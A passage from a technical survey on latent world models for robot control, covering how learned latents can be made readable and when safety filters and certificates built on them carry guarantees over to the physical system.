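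A little variety in the actions removes the ambiguity in principle, but large errors can remain. Zhang and colleagues study a policy that adds random noise of size σ to its usual action. They show that some models with average error δ on the recorded actions have error δ/σ² on a wider range of actions. If σ is 0.1, the error can be a hundred times larger on actions the policy rarely tried. In their experiments, planners based on such models chose action sequences that ended far from the predicted place. Training on more varied actions nearly eliminated the problem.

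The theorem assumes linear, Gaussian dynamics and observations that reveal the whole state. A single photograph of a rolling cart does not show its speed, and a camera may not see the sweets inside a bag, so neither meets the second assumption.

### Recovering single variables

To recover individual variables from a rotated latent, a method needs evidence that changes under rotation. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gets this evidence from how the observations depend on the latent. Its example is a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent number mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing that number moves both.

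Suppose the cup's position affects 100 pixels and the knife's position affects 100 others. With one latent number for each object, there are 200 links between latent numbers and pixels. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees makes each number affect all 200 pixels, which gives 400 links. DSReg starts from a latent that matches the true state up to a rotation and searches for the further rotation with the fewest links. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every variable, apart from its order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and the effects of several variables don't cancel out by coincidence. The sets may overlap or even contain one another, so a lamp that affects every pixel can still be distinguished from the cup.

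In practice, nobody knows the links in advance, so the method estimates them. It picks sample points in the recordings and, for each one, uses similar recordings to fit a simple regression of the observations on the latent numbers. It then adjusts the rotation until the fitted effects are as sparse as possible. Engineers can do this after training, without changing the encoder.

The condition about different sets is harder to meet than it appears, because the theorem counts a pixel as linked to an object if the object ever affects it. If a cup and a knife can both go anywhere on a table, they affect the same pixels. The practical method may still separate them, because they occupy different places around any single recording. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately gave two variables identical sets, DSReg could not separate the two, but it did isolate the pair from all the other variables.

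In simulated and rendered scenes where the conditions held, DSReg recovered single variables almost perfectly. With encoders trained on images, it matched a rotation fitted using the true labels. Three standard techniques that use only the latents left the variables mixed. The team has not yet tested DSReg on a physical robot.

Even with a perfect result, someone has to find out which number corresponds to the cup's position, and that number is in standard deviations with an unknown sign. To write a limit in centimetres, an engineer needs at least two measured cup positions, which fix the scale, sign and zero point if the number varies linearly with position.

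A safety rule may also not need full recovery. A driving planner needs the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but not their colours. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng et al., 2026) proves that training can separate the variables relevant to a task from the irrelevant ones by encouraging each task to depend on few latent variables. The proof does not assume a particular form for the dynamics, but it does assume that the observation reveals the full state.

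### Working with an unreadable latent

Most directly, unreadable coordinates prevent people from writing safety rules by hand. Even when speed is a linear function of a latent with 544 numbers, a speed limit becomes a limit on a weighted sum of those numbers, and someone has to find the weights from data.

Unreadable coordinates also make safety limits hard to audit. A safety engineer can check a limit of 1.5 metres per second against the length of the track and the strength of the brakes. If the limit is a list of 544 weights, the engineer can only test it on examples. Formal verification, which proves that a system stays within its limits, has a related problem. Peper and colleagues point out that proofs about a camera-based controller can use a network that generates the images the camera might see. If that network works from an unreadable latent, the proof covers the generated images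 but guarantees nothing about physical positions and speeds.

Failures are also harder to trace. After the block experiment, Nakamura and colleagues suspected that the world model sometimes mispredicted the result of an action. If one latent number had given a block's tilt in degrees, they could have compared the predicted tilt with the real one and determined whether the failure came from the world model's prediction, the encoder's initial estimate of the tilt, or a margin function that set the limit in the wrong place.

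An engineer can still fit a classifier to examples that people have labelled safe or failed. In the speed-limit example, a simple classifier trained on labelled states from both sides of the limit would learn the line u1 + u2 = √2, even if nobody knew about the rotation. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest recorded state gives each new state the same label in both sets of coordinates, because a rotation preserves distances. Conformal calibration also works, since it needs only a score for each example.

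Researchers disagree about whether readable coordinates reduce the number of examples needed for later learning. Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that better separated factors do. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues report that their rotation improved all six tasks they tried, including controllers fitted to few recordings and a monitor for surprising changes. Their tasks limited each module to a few latent numbers, which is when a rotation matters most. A learner that uses every number gains little from the rotation, because the rotated latent contains the same information.

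### Legibility and information

Whether people can read a latent is separate from whether it contains the information a safety rule needs. For the cart that rolls towards a wall, a latent containing only the gap in metres would be easy to read. But it would be identical for a slow cart that can still stop and a fast one at the same distance that cannot, so no rule that uses only this latent could tell them apart.

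Now suppose the latent consists of two mixtures of the gap d and the speed v, u1 = (d − v)/√2 and u2 = (d + v)/√2, leaving units aside. Neither number means anything to a person, but together they determine the gap and the speed, and therefore the cart's V = d − 0.1 − v²/4, which becomes:

V = (u1 + u2)/√2 − 0.1 − (u2 − u1)²/8

For a cart one metre from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, u1 is about −0.71 and u2 is about 2.12. The formula then gives −0.1, the same value we get by calculating directly from the gap and speed. A classifier or a value network could learn this function from examples.

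This distinction limits what methods like DSReg can do for safety. A rotation does not add or remove information, so it can make a speed readable but cannot restore one that the encoder has discarded. The distinction also means that a latent filter's success is not evidence that the latent is readable. Researchers test whether a latent contains a particular variable by measuring how well another model can predict the variable from it. A poor prediction from a linear model does not prove that the variable is missing.

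### World models with named variables

Some researchers want to train latents whose coordinates correspond to physical quantities from the start. Peper and colleagues call a world model physically interpretable if its latents can be translated into the physical variables that govern the scene, such as positions and speeds, and if predicting in latent space and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then applying the laws of physics. For example, if a latent represents a cart 2 metres from a wall and rolling toward it at a constant 2 metres per second, the latent predicted for half a second later must translate to a gap of 1 metre.

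The definition requires only that a translation exist. A rotated latent would satisfy it, since rotating it back gives the physical state. But engineers must know the translation to check predictions against measurements, write limits in metres and prove statements about physical states. Peper and colleagues also expect such models to handle unfamiliar situations better, because physical laws rule out many of the accidental patterns a network might otherwise learn.

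One recommendation is to encode different information in separate parts of the latent, such as the motion of objects in one part and appearance in another. Another is to make these parts respond properly to known changes, so that moving an object in the image moves its latent position by the matching amount, while changing the brightness leaves that position alone. In two simple simulations, a pole balanced on a cart and a landing spacecraft, each measure reduced the error in predicted physical states, although the second reduced it much less for the cart.

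Another proposal was to split the image generator into smaller parts that are easier to verify. For the spacecraft, this cut the number of parameters by 78% but raised the average image error from 0.19 to 0.31. Peper and colleagues describe their smaller generators' image quality as comparable, which is more accurate for the cart than for the spacecraft.

The remaining recommendation is to use whatever labels are available, including imprecise ones. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) built a system that does this in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*. They reason that sensors such as GPS and radar rarely give an exact position but often give a range. Suppose a position can vary over 10 metres and the label is a range 10% as wide, or 1 metre. If the true position is 3.0 metres, the label might be 2.8 to 3.8 metres. The method averages 50 random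 values from the range, which gives about 3.3 metres here, and penalises the squared distance between the latent number and that average.

The label for this image is wrong by about 0.3 metres. In the experiments, though, the ranges were as likely to lie too far one way as the other, so the errors tended to cancel over many images. If a sensor always read 0.3 metres too far east, the encoder would learn that error along with the position. Mao and colleagues argue that their labels are weaker than ordinary noisy labels because the method never learns the shape of the range. But the training penalty uses only the average, so in effect each variable in each image has one noisy label.

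In their most reliable design, one network first compresses the image into a code without regard to physics, and a second then extracts the physical variables from the code. The dynamics come from textbook equations in which only a few constants are unknown, such as the mass and length of the pole. The model estimates speeds from two consecutive positions, so the prediction step needs no speed labels. On a simulated racing car, this design predicted the state 30 steps ahead more accurately than standard neural networks, whose errors grew quickly. For the pole and the spacecraft, the fitted constants were close to the true ones.

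Mao and colleagues also checked whether the latents preserved enough of the image for control. They rebuilt images from the latents, fed them to an existing controller and counted how often it chose the right action. The two-stage design used a fixed list of 512 codes, while a simpler design learned the image code and the physical variables together, using continuous values.

| Task | Design | Exact labels | Ranges 5% wide | Ranges 10% wide |
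|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Two stages, fixed codes | 97.2% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Pole on a cart | One stage, continuous | 98.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Spacecraft | Two stages, fixed codes | 91.5% | 88.6% | 84.5% |
| Spacecraft | One stage, continuous | 93.0% | 90.5% | 87.1% |

The design that recovered the physical variables best came second on this test, though the differences were small. With the widest ranges, its controller chose a wrong action for the spacecraft about once every six or seven steps.

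The method needs a lot of data and prior knowledge. Each task used 60,000 recordings of at least 50 steps, or at least three million steps in total, each with a range for the physical variables. In the experiments, these ranges came from the simulator's true states. Engineers also have to know which variables matter and which equations govern them. This is reasonable for a pole on a cart, which has four state variables. Nobody has a short list of variables or a simple set of equations for an open bag of sweets, but a filter that learns from labelled pictures of spills needs neither.

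A number with a physical name can also be wrong. If the equations leave out tyre slip or motor delay, the fitted constants may shift to compensate, and the model's value for the car's length would then be inaccurate. Mao and colleagues have not yet tested whether their latents stay accurate when the lighting, surroundings or machine differs from the training data. A latent number trained to track speed will be only as accurate as the encoder is on the new images.

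## When a guarantee in latent space holds in the physical world

A latent safety filter computes its verdict from the latent, but a collision or a spill depends on the physical state. Let h(x) be the true safety function, which is negative when the system breaks the constraint, and let φ(z) be the function that the filter computes. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, call φ a certificate if

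φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x)

for every physical state x that the system can reach, where E is the encoder. A certificate may understate safety but never overstates it, so φ(z) ≥ 0 always implies h(x) ≥ 0.

An encoder usually maps many physical states to the same latent, and these states form the latent's fiber. Since φ has a single value on each fiber, it can be no higher than the lowest value of h there. In the earlier cart example, the latent contains only the gap d to the wall, and h = d − 0.1 − v²/4. At a gap of one metre, h is 0.9 for a stationary cart and −0.1 for a cart moving at 2 metres per second. If 2 metres per second is the top speed, the best certificate is φ(d) = d − 1.1, which treats even a stationary cart as unsafe within 1.1 metres of the wall. If the motor cannot exceed 1 metre per second, the best certificate improves to d − 0.35 with the same encoder, because the cart can't reach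 the most dangerous states on each fiber.

### Errors in the predicted motion

A filter also relies on a learned rule for how the latent will move. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the conjugacy error γ to bound this rule's mistakes. At every physical state in the region considered, the difference between the latent's true velocity and the velocity the rule predicts has length at most γ.

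Their theorem takes φ to be a control barrier function in continuous time, which means that under the learned rule

rate of change of φ ≥ −α φ(z)

Here α is a rate per second, so a larger value lets φ fall faster, the reverse of the fraction α in the step-by-step version. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of φ, which limits its steepness in latent space. The true latent can drift from the prediction by up to γ per second, which can make φ fall faster by up to Lγ. On the physical system, the condition therefore weakens to

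rate of change of φ ≥ −α φ(z) − Lγ

When φ drops to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ can fall no further. An engineer can therefore keep φ above zero by adding a safety margin of Lγ/α.

Lutkus and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six numbers, a position and a heading for each vehicle. The latent state has three, the relative position of the vehicles and the heading of the controlled vehicle. An unmodelled disturbance of up to 1 unit per second pushes the vehicles together, so γ is 1. L is also 1 and α is 2, which gives a margin of 0.5, so the filter uses a minimum distance of 5 instead of 4.5. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed in the worst direction, and the controlled vehicle still reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 units to the other.

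The margin can be larger than necessary. In a related test, the team compressed the four state variables of a cart balancing a pole into two numbers and applied a similar bound to the stability of the pole. The formula bounded the deviation at 3.13, while a direct calculation along simulated runs gave 1.93. The team notes that the demonstration is not a rigorous verification, because they estimated γ and L from sampled states.

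The theorem also requires that no unsafe physical state map to any latent the filter accepts, including those within the margin. The two-vehicle system easily meets this condition because its latent contains the vehicles' relative position, which determines the distance between them. A learned encoder may fail to meet it even when γ is small, because γ concerns only how the latent moves, not what the encoder leaves out.

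### The fiber defect

Mootz and colleagues turn this condition into a second margin. They choose a reference state x_z on each fiber and define the fiber defect D(z) as the largest drop in true safety from x_z to another reachable state on the same fiber. For the cart whose latent contains only the gap, the reference could be the stationary cart. D is then 1 if the top speed is 2 metres per second and 0.25 if it is 1 metre per second.

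Suppose φ is a control barrier function that never exceeds the true safety of the reference state, so φ(z) ≤ h(x_z). The actual state may be worse than the reference by up to D(z), which gives

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

Since φ never falls below −Lγ/α, it follows that

h(x) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

where D without the z is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. Better training of the dynamics can reduce Lγ/α but does nothing about D, which depends on the encoder, the safety function and the reachable states.

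The team's main example has two variables. The encoder keeps x1 and discards x2:

rate of change of x1 = a + c·x2

rate of change of x2 = x1 − k·x2

Here a is the action, c sets how strongly the hidden variable affects the visible one, and k sets how quickly the hidden variable settles. True safety is h = 1 − x1 − 0.5·x2, and the latent barrier is φ = 1 − x1. In the basic case, c and a are both zero, so x1 stays at its starting value of 0.5 and φ also stays at 0.5. The latent model is exact, so γ is zero.

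The hidden variable x2 starts between −0.5 and 0.8. With k at 0.8, it drifts towards 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and never exceeds 0.8. If the reference state has x2 = 0, safety can fall below the reference by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so D is 0.4. The barrier value is 0.5, so true safety is only guaranteed to be at least 0.1. A system that starts with x2 = 0.8 has exactly this minimum safety.

If the hidden variable settles more slowly, it can reach a higher value. When k is 0.5, it drifts towards 1 and true safety approaches zero. When k is 0.25, it drifts towards 2 and true safety approaches −0.5. In both cases the barrier value is still 0.5 and the latent model remains exact.

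A lower bound below zero doesn't guarantee safety, so the filter has to enforce a stricter condition than φ ≥ 0. In the example with k = 0.8, it would have to keep φ ≥ 0.4, which means keeping x1 ≤ 0.6. Mootz and colleagues point out that engineers must recheck the barrier condition at this new boundary, because an action that holds the system at the old boundary may not hold it at the new one.

### When no certificate exists

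The fiber defect can also be infinite. Suppose k is −1, so the hidden variable grows by itself, and let x1 and the action be zero throughout. In one run, x2 starts at exactly zero and stays there, so true safety is always 1. In another, x2 starts at 0.1 and multiplies by about 2.7 every second. True safety is then

h = 1 − 0.05·eᵗ

which becomes negative after 3 seconds and keeps falling. The latent is zero in both runs, so a certificate would need a single value φ(0) that is never higher than h in either run. Even −1,000 is too high, because the second run passes below it after about 9.9 seconds. No finite number works.

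The proof also shows that a runtime monitor using only latents and actions cannot tell the two runs apart. The latents and actions are identical in both runs, so the monitor must raise the alarm in both or in neither. A longer memory doesn't help, and neither does checking the latent model's predictions, which are exact in both runs. Recalibrating the filter's threshold doesn't help either, because the filter gives both runs the same score at every moment. Fixing the problem requires an encoder that keeps x2 or a separate sensor that measures it.

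Mootz and colleagues' proof relies on the discarded variable being invisible in the latent, unstable, and able to lower safety without limit. Removing any one of these properties changes the outcome.

If the variable affects the latent, a monitor with memory may be able to recover it. When c is nonzero, x2 equals the rate of change of x1 minus the action, all divided by c. Weak effects are hard to use because dividing by a small c magnifies measurement errors. When c is 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate becomes an error of 1 in x2, and so an error of 0.5 in safety. It remains an open question how much memory and how precise a signal such a monitor would need as c shrinks.

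A hidden variable that settles has a finite defect, as in the worked example when k is above zero. Mootz and colleagues prove a general version for hidden variables that contract, meaning that any two values move closer together over time under the same latent and action. Their bound requires only the starting range, the rate of contraction and the strength of the outside push. For the example with k at 0.8, the bound is 1.425, more than three times the true defect of 0.4. A designer relying on this bound could not use the barrier reading of 0.5 to guarantee safety.

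A hidden variable's effect on safety may also level off. If h is 1 − x1 − 0.5·tanh(x2), the hidden variable x2 can never lower h by more than 0.5, because tanh never exceeds 1. Then φ(z) = 1 − z − 0.5 is a valid certificate even though x2 grows without limit. For example, a robot's battery might overheat in a way that the latent doesn't show. If overheating only reduces the motor's top speed, and never below a known minimum, designers can base a cautious certificate on that minimum.

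### A test for linear systems

For a linear system x′ = Ax + Ba with latent z = Cx, engineers can check in advance which case applies. They first compute the hidden directions, along which the physical state can change without ever affecting the latent, either immediately or through later motion. They then separate the hidden directions along which changes shrink by themselves from those along which changes grow. The safety function is safety-detectable if it does not change along any of the growing directions. For h = w·x plus a constant, this means that w is perpendicular to all of them.

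If the safety function passes the test, the fiber defect is finite and every barrier that meets the theorem's conditions carries over to the physical system with a finite margin. If it fails, no continuous certificate exists. Mootz and colleagues prove both results under technical conditions, including that the visible part of the state stays within bounds. The test needs only A, C and w, so engineers can run it before training a policy. Its result is the same for every policy that acts on latents, even one with memory, because two states that differ only in a hidden direction always receive the same actions.

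Safety-detectability is a weaker requirement than detectability in ordinary control theory, which requires that no hidden direction grow. In the two-variable system with k = −1, the safety function h = 1 − x1 meets this weaker requirement because it does not depend on x2, while h = 1 − x1 − 0.5·x2 fails it.

The test excludes hidden directions that neither shrink nor grow by themselves, because their behaviour depends on what drives them. When k is zero, x2 adds up x1 over time. If x1 stays at 0.5, x2 rises by 0.5 every second without limit.

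### Two carts with identical latents

Cartpole, the task of balancing a hinged pole on a moving cart, has such a borderline direction. In Mootz and colleagues' simulation, the track extends 2 metres to either side of the centre, and h is 1 − |p|/2 for a cart at position p. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity has enough information to balance the pole, because without friction the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart but not on the cart's position or speed.

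Two runs started with the pole tilted by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees. In the first, the cart stood at the centre of the track. In the second, it was 1.5 metres from the centre and moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second. The two runs had identical latents and forces throughout, but the first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. The latent model predicts the pole just as well without the cart's position as with it, so its accuracy doesn't reveal that the latents omit the position.

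To test whether training removes the cart's position without anyone intending it, Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small neural encoders that turn the four state variables into two numbers. For half of them, the objective rewarded latents that were easy to predict and contained the information needed to copy an expert controller. For the other half, the objective also included a safety readout, a term that penalises latents from which a linear formula cannot recover the cart's position.

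Both groups copied the expert equally well, and 59 of the 60 resulting controllers kept the cart on the track in the test runs. The team left the exception, a plain encoder, out of the main comparison. For each of the others, the team built a barrier from the estimated cart position and checked whether the total margin Lγ/α + D was smaller than the barrier's highest value. If it is not, the theorem cannot guarantee safety anywhere, even at the centre of the track.

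| | Plain encoders | Encoders with a safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recovering the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Average latent-model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect D | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Usable bound, with α = 4 | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The fiber defect completely separated the encoders with the readout from the plain encoders. Some plain encoders mapped a cart near the centre and a cart about 1.5 metres away to almost the same latent. The model error was slightly higher on average for the encoders with the readout, but the ranges overlapped widely.

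Of the 30 encoders with the readout, 3 had a usable bound with α at 1 and all 30 did with α at 8, because a larger α shrinks the margin for model error. The designer chooses α, but it does not appear in the fiber defect, and none of the plain encoders had a usable bound at any setting.

All 59 controllers in the comparison kept the cart on the track, but whether an engineer could have known this from the latent depends on whether the bound was usable. The risk is that the barrier can miss a failure. With the encoder that the team left out, the barrier value was still 0.26 in the run where the cart reached the edge of the track.

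The experiment is far from a robot that works from camera images, because the encoders receive the true physical state as input and their training uses true positions and speeds. The team also estimated D from sampled states, using methods that can overestimate or underestimate it, so even the 29 successful encoders have no proven guarantee. The team did not build a working filter in any of its examples. Its theory covers encoders that treat each moment separately, but many world models carry a memory from one moment to the next.

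### Objectives that reward a harmful omission

Plain training left the cart's position hard to recover in these experiments. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that training with a common objective for world models can lose more information than that. The objective rewards accurate prediction of the next latent and, like LeJEPA, requires the latents as a whole to follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution.

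Suppose a system has two variables, one that halves at every step and another that doubles. An encoder with one latent number can keep the first, rescale it to match the Gaussian, and discard the second. This gives the best possible training score, because prediction is perfect and the latents have the right distribution. But a controller that uses this latent cannot stabilise the system, because it has no information about the variable that doubles. Toso and colleagues prove that a controller using only the latents can stabilise a linear system if and only if every pattern of motion that does not die out by itself is visible in them.

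This does not contradict the theorem of Klindt and colleagues, in which the same kind of training recovers the true state up to a rotation. Their theorem assumes that no variable grows without limit and that the latent has as many dimensions as the state. Toso and colleagues analyse latents with fewer dimensions than the state, so the encoder must leave something out.

The remedy from Toso and colleagues is to add a training task in which a separate network receives the first and last latents of a short recording and must infer the actions the robot took in between. This task is harder if the encoder discards a direction in which the actions move the system. They prove that if the recorded actions are varied enough and the network recovers them exactly, the encoder keeps every direction that the actions can reach within the recording.

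The proof does not guarantee that the encoder keeps everything that matters for safety. A robot's actions do not affect the speed of an approaching car, so the encoder could discard that speed and still recover the actions. Exact recovery is also impossible when the recording contains more action values than the latent can hold, so in practice training the encoder to recover actions only encourages it to keep the directions the proof covers.

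The team tested the remedy on cartpole with camera images and sensor readings. It computed a controller from a linear approximation of each latent model near the upright position. The controller succeeded in none of ten trials with the standard objective and in all ten with the added task. However, planners that repeatedly searched for good action sequences succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials even with the standard objective. The latents therefore retained some information about the pole's motion, but the models described that motion too poorly near the balance point for the linear controller to use.

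Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) find the same weakness and propose another remedy in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*. They simulated a flexible arm with 20 sections and 40 state variables, which can fall over through a single bending motion. They trained one model to predict future latents and another that also had to rebuild the full physical state from those predictions. The controller from the second model brought the arm upright even when some sections started up to 122 degrees from vertical. With the controller from the first model, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

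Rebuilding the state helps because errors in a growing direction build up over time, while errors in a shrinking direction fade. The predictions therefore have to run long enough for this difference to become clear. In a linear version of the arm, the dangerous bend grew by about 13% per step. When training used predictions of up to 10 steps, over which the bend grows about 3.4-fold, none of the 40 models gave a stabilising controller. With 20 steps, over which the bend grows 11-fold, 39 of 40 did.

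Lutkus and colleagues prove that a prediction-only objective can reach its minimum without capturing the unstable direction, no matter how long the predictions run. Training can still capture that direction, as one such objective did in the linear experiments from all eight random starts for predictions of 2 to 20 steps. That objective shaped the cloud using all states along the recorded runs. The analysis assumes that the encoder receives the full physical state, so it does not address what a camera misses.

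### Checking sets of states

All of these bounds evaluate φ at a single latent, although sensors only place the physical state within some range. In Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, a filter encodes the whole range and uses the lowest value of φ on the result. The team describes the range as a zonotope, a symmetric shape with a centre and a list of arrows along which a point may move in either direction. It then calculates a zonotope in latent space that is guaranteed to contain every encoded state. For a linear barrier φ(z) = w·z + b, the lowest value is

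φ(centre) − sum of |w·g| over all arrows g

If φ is 0.05 at the centre and three arrows can change it by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the lowest value is −0.01. A check at the centre alone would pass this state.

A simulated drone had to carry a swinging load through a gate. The encoder reduced 16 state variables to eight numbers, and three barriers covered height, sideways clearance and swing energy. The drone got through in all five scenarios when the filter checked whole sets, in two when it subtracted the same fixed margin from every barrier, and in one when it checked only the centre of each set. The sensor error changed the height barrier by about 12 times as much as the energy barrier, so the fixed margin was too small for height and unnecessarily large for energy.

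Five scenarios are too few for a reliable success rate, and the improvement is not formally guaranteed. The team measured conjugacy errors as large as 2.46 near the gate, far more than the margins it had built in. Better sensors would shrink the sets but would not remove the fiber defect. Even with an exact measurement of the drone's physical state, the encoder could still discard information that the drone's safety depends on.

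Engineers can also map a latent model's long-term behaviour in advance, instead of checking each moment during operation. *V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems observed only through images. An encoder turns each short sequence of frames into one latent. The method divides the latent space into cells and uses the learned dynamics to move the corners of each cell forward in time. It adds a safety radius around each predicted corner to allow for uncertainty, then links the original cell to every cell that the resulting region touches. By following the links, it finds the regions where the system eventually settles and the starting cells that lead to each one. For a humanoid robot, these regions could correspond to standing up or remaining on the floor.

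The map describes the learned model, so it applies to the robot only as far as the model does. The method also removes the background from every image before encoding it. This works for a pendulum, but it could erase an obstacle that a safety constraint refers to.

The planner in *Pixels to Proofs*, which allows for errors in its learned safety score, also checks sets of latents. The score is still the same for all states that share a latent, so the allowance has to cover any differences in their true safety.

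In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) use a model that predicts a set of possible next latents instead of a single one, because physical states in the same fiber (those that share a latent) can move to different places. They divide the latent space into cells and link one cell to another if any state in the first might move to the second. A cell counts as unsafe if any part of an unsafe region might map to it, but it counts as part of the goal only if every reachable state that maps to it is in the goal.

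If every path from a cell reaches the goal without passing through an unsafe cell, then the physical system also reaches the goal safely from every state that maps to that cell. The engineer chooses the confidence level of this guarantee, which was at least 99.99% in the experiments. The team restricted the encoder to a convex neural network so that a program could find safe outlines for the encoded regions from sampled points. The proof also assumes that the true dynamics are smooth enough for the team's error bounds to apply.

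In the largest test, a simulated robot had to steer around obstacles using distance readings in 24 directions. The encoder reduced these readings and the robot's position, 26 variables in all, to two. Building the map took about an hour and three quarters, and the method verified about 48% of the latent space. In one unverified cell near an obstacle, some starting positions led to safe runs and others to collisions, so it would have been wrong to label the whole cell either safe or unsafe.

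The guarantee applies when the controller is fixed, the system has no random disturbances and engineers can measure its full state. Reed and colleagues have not yet extended it to designing controllers. Mootz and colleagues add that restricting the encoder's form does not help when the encoder already exists, as with the pretrained vision network that supplied the latent representation for the bag of Skittles.

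## Measuring how much safety information an encoder keeps

To compute the fiber defect, engineers need the true physical state and a formula for safety. For a robot that handles hot wax or loose rice, they usually have neither, but they do have recordings in which a person or a program can label each moment as safe or failed. Two teams have built measures that need only such labels. Kim and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the opaque bottle, estimate how much information an encoder's output contains about the label. Mootz and colleagues count the safe actions a filter has to block because the latent does not separate them from unsafe ones.

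### Estimation gaps

An estimation gap exists when the observation does not reveal whether the system is breaking the constraint at that moment. Kim and colleagues created one with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax counted as overheated when its average temperature passed 72°C. A colour image shows melted patches but not the temperature, which an infrared image shows directly. They made 180 recordings of a person moving the arm up and down. They trained one world model on the colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images, then built a latent safety filter in each.

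In the test, the task policy held the pan still on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The camera-only filter failed to lift it in 17.

In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone and cools down outside it. The infrared image always shows its heat, but the colour image shows burn marks only after the vehicle has left the zone. The filter that used both kinds of image drove the vehicle out before it overheated. The filter that used only colour images stopped it inside the zone, where its classifier could not detect overheating because the burn marks were not yet visible.

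In classical control, an engineer chooses the state variables by hand and can include a hidden quantity such as temperature. An estimator such as a Kalman filter then tracks how uncertain the temperature's value is. A learned latent has no list of variables, so temperature may be missing without anyone noticing.

### Prediction gaps

A prediction gap exists when a failure is easy to recognise once it has happened but earlier observations do not show that it is coming. For example, a colour image clearly shows rice on a plate, but before the bottle tips, it does not show whether there is any rice inside. Kim and colleagues recorded 650 pouring and tilting movements, half with an empty bottle, and counted a spill when more than five grains fell out. They trained one world model on the camera images and another on the images plus data from a touch sensor on the gripper's finger.

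The team then ran a policy it had trained to spill, which tipped a full bottle 50 times without a filter. The camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one of them.

### Mutual information and accuracy

To detect estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues measure information. Let Y be the safety label and p the share of unsafe moments. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at an observation:

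H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that an observation X removes:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Dividing it by H(Y) gives a share between 0 and 1.

Suppose 10 of 100 images show overheated wax, so the uncertainty H(Y) is 0.47 bits. A classifier that labels every image safe is right 90% of the time but removes none of this uncertainty. A second classifier identifies five of the overheated images, labels the other 95 safe, and is right 95% of the time. Five of those 95 images show overheated wax, so 0.28 bits of uncertainty remain. The second classifier therefore removes only 40% of the uncertainty and misses half of the dangerous cases.

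Nobody can compute H(Y | X) exactly for camera images, so the team trains a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. The probe's average prediction error on held-out recordings, measured in the same units, replaces H(Y | X). Since no probe can beat the best possible predictor, the resulting estimate is a lower bound on the true information.

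| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, camera | 0.962 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 83.8% | 68.7% |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 99.5% | 98.8% |

For wax, accuracy understates the gap between the camera (87.0%) and infrared (96.9%), because most moments are safe and a probe scores well by predicting "safe" most of the time. On the information measure, the camera's value is about a quarter of infrared's. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe moments, also shows the camera's weakness more clearly, because guessing alone would give 50%.

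The camera removes 96.2% of the uncertainty in the rice task, yet the camera-only model failed to predict many of the spills. The probe tests only for information about the present moment, when spilled rice is already visible, so a high score rules out an estimation gap but can't reveal a prediction gap.

The team measures prediction gaps by giving the world model three time steps of a held-out recording, letting it predict the following steps without further observations, and comparing the predicted safety labels with the real ones. In the wax task, about 10% of the real outcomes were unsafe, so always predicting "safe" would be right about 90% of the time. The camera-only model was right in 83% of cases, and the model with infrared in 98%. Most of the camera-only model's errors were false alarms. In one sequence, for example, it predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating.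 This may explain the failed trials, since a backup policy trained inside such a model has little reason to lift the pan.

This test barely detects the rice problem. Both models had F1 scores of about 0.99, even though they had performed very differently in the robot trials. The difference appeared only when their predictions disagreed, and in those cases the model with touch was right about three times as often. An engineer with only one model and its average score would not have seen the problem.

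Mootz and colleagues point out in their work on the fiber defect that both tests are empirical. The wax probe was also based on little data. Kim and colleagues split 40 recordings into 32 for training, four for calibration and four for evaluation.

A probe also cannot determine whether a world model's predictions depend on a quantity. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a simulated robot finger that pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, stiffness and drag. A linear probe recovered drag much less well from one model's latents than the raw recordings allowed, yet the glides that model forecast became shorter with drag at almost exactly the right rate. A probe recovered drag almost perfectly from another model's latents, so a safety engineer who relied on the probe would have preferred that model, even though it forecast longer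 glides for objects with more drag.

### Remedies and their cost in caution

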